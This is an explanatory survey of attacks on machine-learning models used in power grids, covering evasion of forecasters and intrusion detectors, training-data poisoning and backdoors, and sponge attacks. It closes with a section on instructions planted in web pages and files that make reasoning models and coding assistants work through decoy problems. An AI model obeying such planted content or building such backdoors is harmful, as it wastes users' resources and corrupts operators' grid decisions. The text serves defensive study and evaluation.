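The margin is much thinner after a blackout, when a small section of the grid may be running on a few local sources. Heaters and refrigerators that have been off all start together, so demand is temporarily higher than normal. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* models this as

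P(t) = P₀(1 + a·e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

where P₀ is normal demand, a is the size of the surge at reconnection time t₀, and τ sets how quickly it fades. If a neighbourhood normally uses 100 kilowatts and a is 1, it draws 200 kilowatts when power returns. A forecast of 80 kilowatts leads the operator to plan for only 160, so the surge doubles the error from 20 kilowatts to 40.

The paper tested this kind of error on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid. The attacker changed only the weather inputs with the largest gradients, which made some stages of the restoration plan impossible to carry out. Either supply could not match demand or the local sources could not change their output fast enough, which can leave critical loads without power. An operator could limit the damage by reconnecting customers in small groups and measuring actual demand before adding the next group.

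### Forecasters built on large pretrained models

Newer forecasters start from a large model already trained on data from many fields, so a utility needs little or no training data of its own. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked three of them: TimeGPT, a commercial service; TimesFM, which Google has released publicly; and Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to numerical series. The attacker altered the past values that the models use to forecast, and relied only on querying the models. The table shows R², the share of the variation in demand that the forecast explains. A forecaster that always predicts the average scores 0%.

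| Forecaster | Northern Illinois, unaltered | Northern Illinois, altered | Romania, unaltered | Romania, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 78.4% | 61.4% | 93.6% | 63.4% |
| Time-LLM | 71.0% | 62.7% | 69.4% | 50.3% |
| TimesFM | 77.4% | 59.0% | 88.3% | 70.5% |

White-box attacks did much more damage. On the Northern Illinois data, the fast gradient sign method reduced TimesFM's R² to 43.5%, and projected gradient descent to 16.1%. These attacks pushed the forecast towards zero, which in the normalised data probably means average demand. If so, the forecast would be too flat and understate the peaks, when operators most need enough generators.

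Anyone can download TimesFM, so an attacker doesn't have to extract the model if a utility uses it exactly as Google published it. Fine-tuning the model on the utility's data would make the public version a less exact copy.

An operator can check the past demand data that goes into these models. A region's demand has to equal its generation plus net imports, minus losses, and separate meters record those quantities. This check does not work for a single household or small feeder, where the operator may have only one meter.

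### Wrong labels for waveforms, faults and stability

Sánchez Collado reports that Tian, Wang and colleagues tailored distortions to individual power-quality signals, and that these were smaller than the distortions the fast gradient sign method produces. The signals came from a mathematical model. Sánchez Collado trained a network on the same 17 classes, and it labelled 98.15% of unaltered test signals correctly.

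If an attacker disguises a voltage sag as a normal wave, the operator sees nothing unusual in the list of events. A simple calculation would often expose the error. Suppose the voltage has fallen to 70% of its normal effective value, and the attacker changes each sample by at most 2% of the normal peak. The effective value can then rise to no more than about 73%, still far below the 90% threshold engineers usually use to define a sag. More complicated disturbances are harder to recognise with one threshold, which is why utilities want a learning model.

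A wrong fault location can delay repairs. Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, simulated short circuits in four zones of a 13-node distribution grid. Their model used 48 features computed from voltage signals and classified the fault zone correctly in 71.3% of cases. A white-box attacker who changed each feature by at most 0.04 reduced this to 16.0% with the basic iterative method and 16.6% with the fast gradient sign method, both below the 25% expected from random guessing.

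The paper reports the larger drop in accuracy as a 345% degradation because it divides the drop by the accuracy after the attack. As a share of the original accuracy, the drop is 78%. A bigger problem is that the model was poor even before the attack, identifying the type of fault correctly in only 45.7% of cases. Few utilities would send out crews based on its diagnoses.

Attacks designed to make the network choose a particular wrong zone left accuracy higher, at 26.5% to 63.1%. These figures do not measure how often the network chose the zone the attacker wanted. In the paper's illustration, a repair crew drives to zone 3 while the fault is in zone 2. Control room operators could avoid that mistake by checking which circuit breaker opened and where customers have reported outages.

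An attacker targeting stability assessment would want the model to classify a dangerous state as stable. The operator might then postpone a precaution, such as lowering the flow on a heavily loaded line. Ardito and colleagues summarise a study in which Song and colleagues attacked such a model with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, DeepFool and universal perturbations, then used adversarial training to protect it. Running the full simulation for the cases closest to the stability limit is a sensible check, but the simulation uses the same measurements, so false data that passes the residual test could make its results wrong too.

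Attacks on stability models may be closer to practice than attacks on learned control. Zhang and colleagues describe a decision-tree method for security assessment that researchers validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans. The European project iTesla built a similar tool for the continent's transmission grid.

### Misleading a controller that switches lines

RTE, the French transmission operator, hopes to use machine learning to run its network safely and autonomously, according to Zhang and colleagues. A reinforcement-learning controller could, for example, relieve overloaded lines by changing how substations connect them. Such a controller typically scores every available action and chooses the highest-scoring one.

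Suppose the controller scores "split substation A" at 5.2 and "open line B" at 4.9. The attacker only has to make the second action score higher than the first. They can treat the difference between the two scores as a single output and follow its gradient. Changing that difference by slightly more than 0.3 is enough to make the controller open the line.

The numbers are invented, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such an attack would succeed, but they illustrate how control differs from forecasting. Unlike a wrong forecast, which does not change tomorrow's weather, a wrong switching action immediately changes the flows on which the controller bases its next decision. The attacker may need only one mistake at a time of high demand, because the controller must then handle a grid state that it rarely encountered in training.

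An operator would see an unexpected switching command, or a proposed one if a person must approve it. Simulating the action before carrying it out would show that opening line B overloads another line. As with stability assessment, the simulation helps only if it starts from correct measurements.

### An intrusion detector with two classifiers

Sánchez Collado tested evasion on a detector for Modbus traffic in a laboratory substation. The data contained 39,704 normal instances and 1,150 attack instances, each with six features, such as the function code and the data values. The two classifiers trained on the data were a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features as the score described earlier does, and a random forest.

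The attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector and changed the two most influential features, the Modbus address and the length of the message's data unit. The table gives the share of attack instances that each classifier detected:

| Type of attack | Support vector machine, before | After | Random forest, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 94.8% | 0% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
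| Data modification | 88.9% | 0% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Man-in-the-middle | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 0% |

The change helped the random forest, which then caught every data-modification instance. In a linear model, this change to the features lowers every message's score by the same amount. A random forest compares features with thresholds, and the new values probably fell in a range that its trees associated with attacks. An operator who ran both classifiers and investigated alarms from either would have caught all the altered data-modification traffic but only 1% of the denial-of-service traffic.

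The changes reached 59.3% of the address's range in the data and 40.1% of the length's, although the dissertation describes them as minimal. Checking messages against a list of the addresses and lengths that each device normally uses might catch many of the changes. The operator would get no alarm from the denial-of-service attack but would notice that the readings had stopped, because flooding the network broke the connection between the controller and the solar-panel model it was supervising. Sánchez Collado altered the features and did not send working messages over the network, so the experiment did not test whether real traffic could carry these changes.

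Weak detectors can make attacks look more effective than they are. *Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* (2025) tested a network that distinguishes attacks from normal operation using grid measurements and logs. The network's accuracy fell from 77% to between 47% and 69%, depending on the attack method. But the paper's figures for precision and recall imply that about 81% of the test data belonged to one class, so a detector that always chose that class would have been more accurate than the network was before any attack. The paper also trained networks on altered samples, so its results mix evasion with poisoning.

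Mutua and colleagues used data from the same testbed and tried to model a more realistic attacker, an insider with administrative access to the network but limited knowledge of the detector. They criticise earlier studies for letting attackers change any feature freely, even when that breaks the connections between features. Their own attacks also lowered the performance of all three classifiers they tested, including a random forest.

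### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion by including altered inputs in its training. At each step, the training program searches for the permitted change that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. In mathematical terms, it looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

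where L measures the error and y is the correct answer. For a linear forecaster, the worst error an attacker can cause is

|y − f(x)| + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the largest possible shift, described at the start of this section, so training favours smaller weights.

Smaller weights also make the model less sensitive to real changes. Suppose a forecaster correctly adds 60 megawatts for each extra degree Fahrenheit, and adversarial training lowers this to 40. An attacker who adds 4°F to the input can now raise the forecast by only 160 megawatts instead of 240. But on a day that is 10°F hotter than usual, the forecast is 200 megawatts too low even without an attack. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how well the operator copes with hot days.

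Ardito and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial training made a classifier of grid events more resistant to particular attacks. Ma and colleagues warn that the method needs examples of attacks and often worsens performance on unaltered inputs. Utilities that rent TimeGPT cannot use the method because they cannot retrain the model. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Detect, Repair and Audit* that it suits large pretrained forecasters badly, because retraining them is expensive and they may learn to resist only the attacks they have seen.

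### Checking inputs before the model uses them

Input validation leaves the model unchanged and looks for signs of tampering in the data. Pretrained forecasters accept inputs of different lengths, so Ma and colleagues split a record into shorter ones, for example by taking every second hour, and compare the resulting forecasts. Forecasts from unaltered data usually have similar shapes. An attacker's changes work together across the whole record, so the forecasts tend to differ when each shorter record contains only some of them.

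The operator needs only unaltered data to set the alarm threshold. On the Northern Illinois data, the check missed at most 1% of altered inputs to TimesFM, including those from white-box attacks, and wrongly rejected 3.9% of unaltered ones. For an hourly forecast, that would be about one false alarm a day. Across the main tests of all three forecasters, the check missed up to 8.7% of altered inputs and rejected up to 7.2% of unaltered ones. Many of these tests used fewer than 100 unaltered records, so a few errors change the percentages a lot.

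An attacker could try to evade the check by finding changes that lower every shortened forecast in the same way. Ma and colleagues mainly compare forecasts by their correlation, which ignores their level, so two forecasts that are both 10% too low at every hour correlate perfectly. These tests may not reveal this weakness. In one, the attack altered only 40% of the values and the check missed 1% of those inputs, but the attack did not try to make the shortened forecasts agree. Comparing the forecasts' levels as well as their shapes would make the check harder to evade.

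Rejecting a suspicious input leaves the operator without a forecast, so Shi and colleagues try to repair the input. Their detector combines six smaller models, each using different evidence. The best version achieved an F1 score above 0.91 in every test, while TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detection never exceeded 0.32. The comparison favours the new detector because it was trained on labelled examples of altered inputs. It might do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

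To repair an input, the program finds a similar unaltered period in the same customer's history and uses it to decide how much rapid fluctuation to remove. On the Northern Illinois data, this halved the attack's effect on Time-LLM's forecasts in one test, measured by squared error, but reduced its effect on TimesFM's by only about 10%. The repaired inputs were still less accurate than a flat line at the true average. Their squared error was 1.58 times the variance of demand, down from 2.42 before the repair, while the flat line's would be 1. Unless a few unusual records dominate these averages, an operator looking at a graph of the attacked inputs would probably have noticed the attack.

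Repair can also make forecasts worse, particularly when the detector has wrongly rejected an honest input. Shi and colleagues count a repair as harmful if it raises the forecast error by more than 1%. This happened in 5.4% of repairs, and in 2.1% when the program attempted a repair only if it found a sufficiently similar period. During rare events, it found one for 55% of rejected inputs, and 9.7% of repairs were harmful. When it finds no such period, the system falls back on a persistence forecast, which assumes that demand will continue much as before and is therefore a poor guide in a heatwave or storm.

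## Training data altered to cause chosen errors

An attacker who alters the training data may only have to succeed once, because the model keeps making the chosen errors until somebody retrains it on clean data. In an evasion attack, the attacker has to alter the model's inputs every time they want an error.

According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker can corrupt training data by falsifying measurements while the utility is collecting them, changing the labels, or breaking into the server that stores the data. Training data can also be corrupted by accident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that recordings of an attack can end up among normal data because a label is missing, a time window is misaligned or somebody merges two files carelessly.

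### How false examples move a decision boundary

Suppose a simple intrusion detector counts the commands a device receives each minute. It learns the average count for normal minutes and for minutes with an attack, and puts its boundary halfway between them. If the averages are 20 and 80, the boundary is 50. An attacker adds 100 false examples to the 900 normal ones in the training data, each with 70 commands and the label "normal". The normal average rises to 25 and the boundary to 52.5, so the detector accepts an attack that sends 51 commands a minute.

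The shift barely changes overall accuracy. If only 40 of 100,000 test minutes have 51 or 52 commands, accuracy can fall by at most 0.04 percentage points. But an attacker who always sends 51 commands a minute will never trigger an alarm.

In a neural network, no simple formula links a false example to the boundary. The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

choose P to minimise L(a, θ*), where θ* minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

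Here D is the honest training data, P is the set of false examples, and a is the attack that the attacker wants the model to accept as normal. In the inner problem, the utility trains its model as usual, looking for the parameters θ* with the lowest error L on all the training data, including P. The attacker searches for a P that leads to parameters under which the model accepts a as normal.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

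Targeted poisoning makes a model give wrong outputs for inputs that occur without the attacker's help, such as one type of voltage sag. The attacker doesn't have to alter the live data, but a test with enough sags of that type will reveal the errors. A backdoor causes errors only when the attacker adds a trigger to the live data, such as a small ripple in the past day's readings, so tests on ordinary data reveal little or nothing.

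### Targeted poisoning of three grid models

Sánchez Collado tried targeted poisoning on three models. The first was the power-quality network described earlier, whose inputs have 640 features. The aim was to make it label disturbances as normal. As in the S7 experiment, SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation ranked the features by influence. Sánchez Collado added random noise to high-ranked features in the training data, retrained the network and tested it on unaltered signals. The table gives averages and standard deviations:

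| Features altered | How chosen | Accuracy | Disturbances labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.15% ± 0.79 | 26 ± 5 |
| 15 | Ranked high by all three methods | 97.70% ± 0.80 | 96 ± 38 |
| 39 | Ranked high by SHAP and LIME | 96.42% ± 1.48 | 227 ± 135 |
| 43 | Ranked high by SHAP and relevance propagation | 97.05% ± 2.41 | 276 ± 372 |
| 160 | Ranked high by SHAP | 79.73% ± 9.14 | 1,056 ± 840 |
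| 160 | At random | 69.45% ± 14.17 | 1,063 ± 743 |

The dissertation highlights the attack on 43 features, which multiplied the targeted errors by more than ten but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. A utility that checks only accuracy might well accept this model. Random noise on 160 features caused almost four times as many targeted errors, but it reduced accuracy to 69.45%, so the utility would surely reject that model.

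The average of 276 errors is a poor guide to what an attacker could expect. The number of errors cannot be negative, so a standard deviation of 372 suggests that a few runs had very many errors and most had far fewer. Five runs would give these figures if, for example, four produced 110 errors each and one produced 940. Each disturbance the model labels normal also lowers its accuracy, so the most damaging runs were probably the least stealthy. The attack on 15 features is better evidence that an attack can be stealthy. It caused only 96 targeted errors on average, but the number varied less between runs, and accuracy stayed within the clean model's usual variation.

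The experiment also doesn't show that the explanation methods helped. The only random attack altered 160 features, so there is no way to tell whether altering 43 random features would have done as much damage.

The second model, a random forest that detects intrusions in Sampled Values traffic, allows a fairer comparison because no attack altered more than eight of its 32 features. Before poisoning, it labelled 81 attack instances as normal. Noise on eight random features raised this to 97 (standard deviation 4). Noise on the eight features from the most effective ranking raised it to 197 (standard deviation 9), while accuracy fell only from 99.53% to 99.02%. The choice of features clearly mattered for this model, and the result was consistent across five runs.

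Attacks on this detector caused 194 and 197 errors when two explanation methods were each used alone to choose which features to alter, while the best combination of methods led to 190. These results don't support Sánchez Collado's conclusion that attacks work best on features that several methods agree on. Agreement between methods did allow a smaller attack, which caused 180 errors by altering only five features.

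The third model, a detector for MMS traffic, never labelled an attack as normal, whichever features the noise affected. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 99% in the guided attacks, so its errors must have been false alarms or attacks labelled as the wrong type. All three experiments assume that the attacker can write to the training data, apparently to all of it.

### Gradual drift

A model that keeps learning in use can be poisoned by someone who has no access to stored data. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 units above the mean it has learned. After each accepted reading, it updates the mean:

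new mean = old mean + 0.05 × (reading − old mean)

The attacker always sends a reading 2.9 above the current mean. No reading raises an alarm, and each one moves the mean up by 0.145:

| Updates so far | Learned mean | Next reading | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 3.045 | 3.145 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| 20 | 2.90 | 5.80 | 5.90 |

After 20 updates the mean has risen by 2.9, and the detector accepts a reading almost twice as high as its original alarm level.

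*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how quickly such an attack can progress. If the detector averages a fixed number of readings, n, then i attack readings can move the mean by i/n times the alarm distance. If it starts with n readings and never discards any, the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) times that distance, because each new reading counts for less. With n = 20, which corresponds to the 5% rule above, moving the mean by three alarm distances takes 60 attack readings in the first case and at least 382 in the second. But a detector that never discards old readings also adapts slowly to the real changes that the updates are meant to track.

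Genuine readings pull the mean back. If one reading in ten comes from the attacker and the others average zero, the mean in the example levels off at about 0.32. Limiting each source's share of the updates is therefore a good defence for a detector that learns from many devices, but it does not help one that learns from a single sensor the attacker controls. Kloft and Laskov also analyse a detector that stops learning when false alarms become too frequent. These alarms occur because genuine readings look abnormal once the mean has moved far enough from them.

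Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested gradual poisoning on recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Their neural network detector periodically retrained on recent data that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector and controlled one water-level sensor. The attacker wanted the detector to accept a false level that would cause a tank to overflow or run dry. The simpler of two methods moved the false readings towards that level in the largest steps that raised no alarm.

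When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, this method succeeded for all seven planned attacks, and six needed no more than three poisoned sequences. When the detector examined 30 at a time, six of the seven still succeeded, but they needed 5 to 39 poisoned sequences. Halving the alarm threshold also made many of the attacks tested at that setting fail, and the researchers could have cut the threshold to a quarter without causing false alarms on this dataset.

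Earlier the same year, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported that a detector of the same general type resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the same dataset. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement, since the later results depend heavily on the threshold and the sequence length.

Some models store old examples and train on them again at every update so that they don't forget what they learned earlier. According to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a false label among these examples damages the model again at each update, and the damage accumulates.

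Theorists have started to derive guarantees for models that keep learning. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) covers attackers who watch how the model responds and adapt their false data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a defence that checks batches of data against each other still converges if the number of poisoned batches grows more slowly than the total. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who keeps poisoning one batch in ten.

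### Forecasters with a hidden trigger

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) built backdoors into models that forecast solar output and other local resources for distribution grids. Operators use such forecasts to schedule batteries, charge electric vehicles and control voltage. The attack identifies the hours when a wrong forecast would do the most damage. It then takes a real pattern from past data that would be harmful if forecast at those hours and adjusts it to do more harm. The forecaster is trained to predict this pattern whenever a small trigger appears in the recent history.

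With the trigger present, the cost of running the simulated grids averaged 18.5% above the lowest possible, compared with 1.3% for a clean forecaster. In one case the forecast showed too much solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough beforehand. The operator had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging. If the operator could not interrupt charging, the scheduling software found no workable plan. In each task's tests, however, the voltage left its permitted range less than 1% of the time on average, so the measured harm was mostly financial.

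Without the trigger, the average forecast error was only 4% to 16% higher than a clean model's. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did no better than guessing at identifying poisoned data.

Chen and colleagues describe their attacker as having no access to the forecaster's architecture or training. But their method trains the forecaster and the trigger together, using a special error measure for both. An outsider who can only insert false data could not do this, so the results are more relevant to a dishonest supplier or an intruder on a supplier's computers.

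Researchers have also put backdoors into models that detect and locate faults. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, report success after poisoning 10% of the training data. That share is large enough that a random sample of 50 training examples would almost certainly include some poisoned ones, although an inspector would still have to recognise the trigger.

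### Forecasters that several participants train together

In federated learning, several participants train one model without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the parameters to a server, which averages them. If one participant shifts a parameter by 10, the average shifts by 5 in a group of two and by 2 in a group of five.

Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, tested an attack with 20 Australian households that forecast their demand and solar output. To make the other households' forecasts wrong between 10:30 and 12:30, the attackers altered only the training data for those hours. A neural network learned which alterations would do the most harm. Sievers and colleagues call this a backdoor, but Vassilev and colleagues define a backdoor as requiring access both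 during training and while the model is in use. By that definition, this attack is closer to targeted poisoning, because the trigger is the time of day and the attacker doesn't need to add anything once the model is in use.

The attack on solar forecasts increased the honest households' forecast error by 48% in the chosen hours. It also increased their error by 25% during the rest of the day, which makes the attack easier to notice. The attack on demand forecasts was harder to notice but weaker, increasing error by 9% in the chosen hours and 2% outside them.

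The table shows how well four defences worked against the attack. It gives the change in error during the chosen hours, compared with a jointly trained model that nobody had attacked. The figures without a defence come from separate runs and differ slightly from those above.

| Defence | Demand | Solar output | Demand minus solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10% | +45% | +27% |
| Groups of five instead of two | −4% | +14% | +8% |
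| Less weight for inaccurate participants | +13% | +10% | +21% |
| Each household retrains the model on its own data | −4% | 0% | −4% |
| All three together | −12% | +1% | −11% |

Retraining was the most effective single defence. The negative figures probably have little to do with security, because a model that adapts to one household's habits forecasts better with or without an attack. Giving less weight to inaccurate participants barely improved demand forecasts, perhaps because errors in two hours have little effect on accuracy over the whole day.

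Defense was difficult in this test partly because each group of two contained one attacker, making half of all participants hostile. A real group of households would be larger, but a group of utilities might not be. In 2024, *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting* tested poisoning on hourly demand data from three large areas of the United States, a setup closer to several utilities sharing a forecaster. The model resisted attacks better when participants exchanged updates directly instead of through a central server, but with only three participants, one attacker still supplies a third of the updates.

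Zuo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Learning Framework with Knowledge Distillation*, list security vulnerabilities among the problems with existing methods for joint forecasting across regions. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of grid studies, describes a possible remedy, which is to group the participants' updates by similarity and look for outliers. A utility with unusual customers might also be an outlier, even if no one had tampered with its data.

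### Protecting and testing the training data

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who has changed it since. If a utility discovers that an intruder controlled a meter in March, it can use this record to remove that meter's March readings and then retrain the model. Digital signatures can also show whether anyone has altered a stored reading. Neither measure detects a sensor that reports false values from the start, because its readings come from the recorded source and nobody has changed them since.

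Outlier removal deletes training examples that differ too much from the rest. It works against crude poisoning, such as the 100 false examples with 70 commands a minute, but does little against gradual drift, in which every reading stays below the alarm level. It may also delete records of storms and rare faults, which are often the examples most useful for training a grid model. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes that most standard cleaning methods assume only a small share of the data is false. This assumption can fail for a model that learns from one new batch at a time, because an attacker may control most of a batch.

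The damage from altered training data also depends on the model. Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on normal data from the Singapore water plant, then trained them again with recorded attacks added as if they were normal. Adding attacks equal to 1% of the normal data cut the F1 scores of four detectors by half or more, in one case from 0.87 to 0.31. A detector based on principal component analysis, which learns only the main ways in which readings vary together, started lower, at 0.81, but never lost more than 0.05, even when the added attacks equalled 10% of the normal data.

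Part of the damage may come from how the researchers divided the data. For most detectors, they assigned individual readings to training and testing at random, so an attack reading added to the training data could have been recorded only seconds apart from a test reading of the same attack. Detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours would find a close match and classify the attack as normal. They might do better against an attack that is not in the training data.

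Ozbek and colleagues kept their test data clean, and a utility that did the same would have noticed the fall in F1 score before installing any of the damaged detectors. For targeted poisoning, the test should report errors separately for each class. Overall accuracy hid most of the damage to Sánchez Collado's power-quality network, but the number of disturbances labelled normal rose from 26 to 276.

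A test for poisoning needs enough examples of each class. If poisoning makes a model miss 5% of the cases of a rare fault, a test with 20 such cases has more than a one-in-three chance of showing no errors. The utility also has to keep the test data out of reach of anyone who can alter the training data. If a model keeps learning, comparing each version only with the previous one could miss gradual drift, so the utility should also compare each version with a trusted one from months earlier.

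Testing each class separately will not expose a backdoor unless the test data contain the trigger. A utility that buys a forecasting model could retrain it on its own clean records. Retraining removed the midday errors in the household experiment, but those errors came from training a small model on altered data. A backdoor that a supplier deliberately trained into a larger model might survive.

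## Denial of service by exhausting computation

An attacker can reduce a learning model's availability without making any of its answers wrong. Sponge attacks use inputs that take more computation to process, which delays the model's answers. A correct intrusion alarm is of little use if it arrives after the intruder has opened the breaker. These attacks only work on models whose computation varies with the input, and many grid models do almost the same amount for every input.

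### Why some inputs cost more than others

A plain neural network performs the same multiplications for every input. Several common designs save time or energy on ordinary inputs, so an attacker may be able to find inputs that take longer or use more energy.

Some chips skip multiplications by zero. Many neurons in a ReLU network output zero, and *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that, on average, 44% of the operations in such networks involve zeros. The chip can skip fewer multiplications when an input activates more neurons.

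A network with early exits measures the confidence of its prediction after a few layers and stops if the confidence is high enough. If a ten-layer network usually stops after the third layer, an ambiguous input that passes through all ten takes about 3.3 times as long.

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until they reach an end marker, so longer answers take more computation. Computation also depends on the number of input tokens, which varies with spelling. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens, the same word with one wrong letter makes seven, and a string of the same length that alternates letters and slashes makes 16. For reasoning models, computation also varies because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and write more of them when a problem seems to need it.

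### How slow answers become a backlog

Suppose a detector receives ten records a second and takes 40 milliseconds to label each one. Its processor is busy 40% of the time. If an attack triples the labeling time to 120 milliseconds, the detector completes only 8.3 records a second. After a minute it is 100 records behind, and the newest record waits 12 seconds before the detector starts on it.

If r records arrive each second and each takes s seconds to process, the detector falls behind when r × s exceeds 1, and the backlog grows by r − 1/s records a second. In the example, the detector falls behind once records take more than 2.5 times as long as normal. A smaller slowdown causes only short delays, which occur when several records arrive together.

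An attacker can overload the processor by altering only about one record in 19 if each altered record takes 30 times as long to process as a normal one. The detector recovers fairly quickly once the attack stops. After the minute of attack described above, it has 12 seconds of slow records left to process while normal ones keep arriving, and it catches up in about 20 seconds.

Sending 16 extra ordinary records a second would overload the same processor. Limiting the number of records from each source would stop that flood, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that such limits are not enough against sponge inputs, which increase the computation each query requires rather than the number of queries.

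### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for inputs that take a model a lot of time or energy to process. The algorithm starts with random inputs, measures how much time or energy each one takes, keeps the tenth that take the most, then combines and alters those to make the next generation. An attacker who can query the model and time its answers needs no other information about it. The table shows the time or energy used on a graphics processor as a multiple of that used for ordinary text of the same length. The attacker in these tests could also see inside the model.

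| Task | Input length | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge text | Time, sponge text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| English to French translation | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German translation | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |

The first task has only two possible answers, so an attacker can increase the number of input tokens but not the length of the output. With a translator, the attacker can also make the output very long. On Microsoft's Azure translator, a 50-character input sometimes produced a translation thousands of characters long, and the response time rose from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds.

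Image-recognition networks were much harder to slow down. The best sponge images raised energy use by 1% to 3% on a simulated chip that skips zeros, and the difference was too small to measure reliably on a graphics processor. A grid model that takes a fixed list of measurements and returns a label or a number is more like these networks than like a translator. In the queue example, a 3% increase would raise the time per record from 40 milliseconds to about 41.

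Sponge inputs also transfer to models that the attacker cannot query, but with less effect. Text that made one translator 43 times slower made three others only 1.6 to 3.3 times slower. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), searching for sponge inputs by querying the target can take a prohibitively long time, partly because the target responds more slowly as the search finds better inputs.

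### Sponge poisoning

Cinà and colleagues moved the attack to training, so that the finished model uses more energy on every input. The attacker changes what the training program minimises:

min over w of [ Σ over D of L(x, y, w) − λ · Σ over P of E(x, w) ]

Here w stands for the network's parameters, D for the training data, L for the error and P for the examples the attacker controls. E estimates how many neurons are active, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. Each neuron with output φ contributes

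φ² / (φ² + σ)

to E, where σ is a small constant. With σ at 0.0001, two neurons with outputs of 5 and 0 contribute 1.00 in total, while two with outputs of 0.1 contribute 1.98. The network can therefore raise E by making many neurons slightly active, which has little effect on its answers.

The table shows three of the results. The energy ratio is the energy used with zero-skipping divided by the energy used without it, so a ratio of 1 means zero-skipping saves no energy.

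| Images | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, poisoned | Increase in energy | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 0.749 | 0.922 | 23% | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| Traffic signs | 0.708 | 0.956 | 35% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Faces | 0.627 | 0.984 | 57% | 77.1% | 79.7% |

A utility that tested only accuracy would accept the last two networks. But the attack can at most cancel the chip's energy savings. For the network trained on faces, the largest possible increase in energy use is 59%, and the attack would not affect a processor that doesn't skip zeros. Even if delay rose as much as energy use, the detector in the queue example would take 63 milliseconds per record and still keep up. Cinà and colleagues estimated energy with a chip simulator and did not measure delay, although the word "latency" is in their title.

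As with the backdoored forecasters described earlier, the attacker must control part of the training process, as a contractor or a participant in federated learning might. Inserting false records is not enough. More recent attacks don't need to interfere with training. SkipSponge, described in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), edits the parameters of a finished model, so an intruder who can write to the model file could use it.

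Further training with the sign of λ reversed can repair a poisoned network, but Cinà and colleagues found that this takes about as long as training a new one. They conclude that the owner should discard the network. Replacing it is expensive for a company that hired a contractor because it could not afford the training, but a utility with a small load forecaster could simply train a new one.

### Reasoning models and agents

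Slowdowns have become much larger since researchers began attacking reasoning models. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid a decoy problem in web pages and documents that a model reads to answer a question. The model works through the decoy in intermediate steps that users often cannot see, then answers the original question normally. The most effective decoys have many small steps that the model can check. Sudoku puzzles took 21,080 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 8,923 for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

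On simple factual questions, the attack increased the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model from 160 tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as many, and every answer was still correct. On murder-mystery puzzles, reasoning rose from 1,300 tokens to 7,710, or six times as many. The attack's decoy added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens, so the multiples differ mainly because the factual questions needed less reasoning to begin with. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the user would wait over a minute longer.

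Newer models were no more resistant. Under the same attack, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, produced 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from early 2025. Instructions planted in a file that a coding assistant reads increased reasoning 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode.

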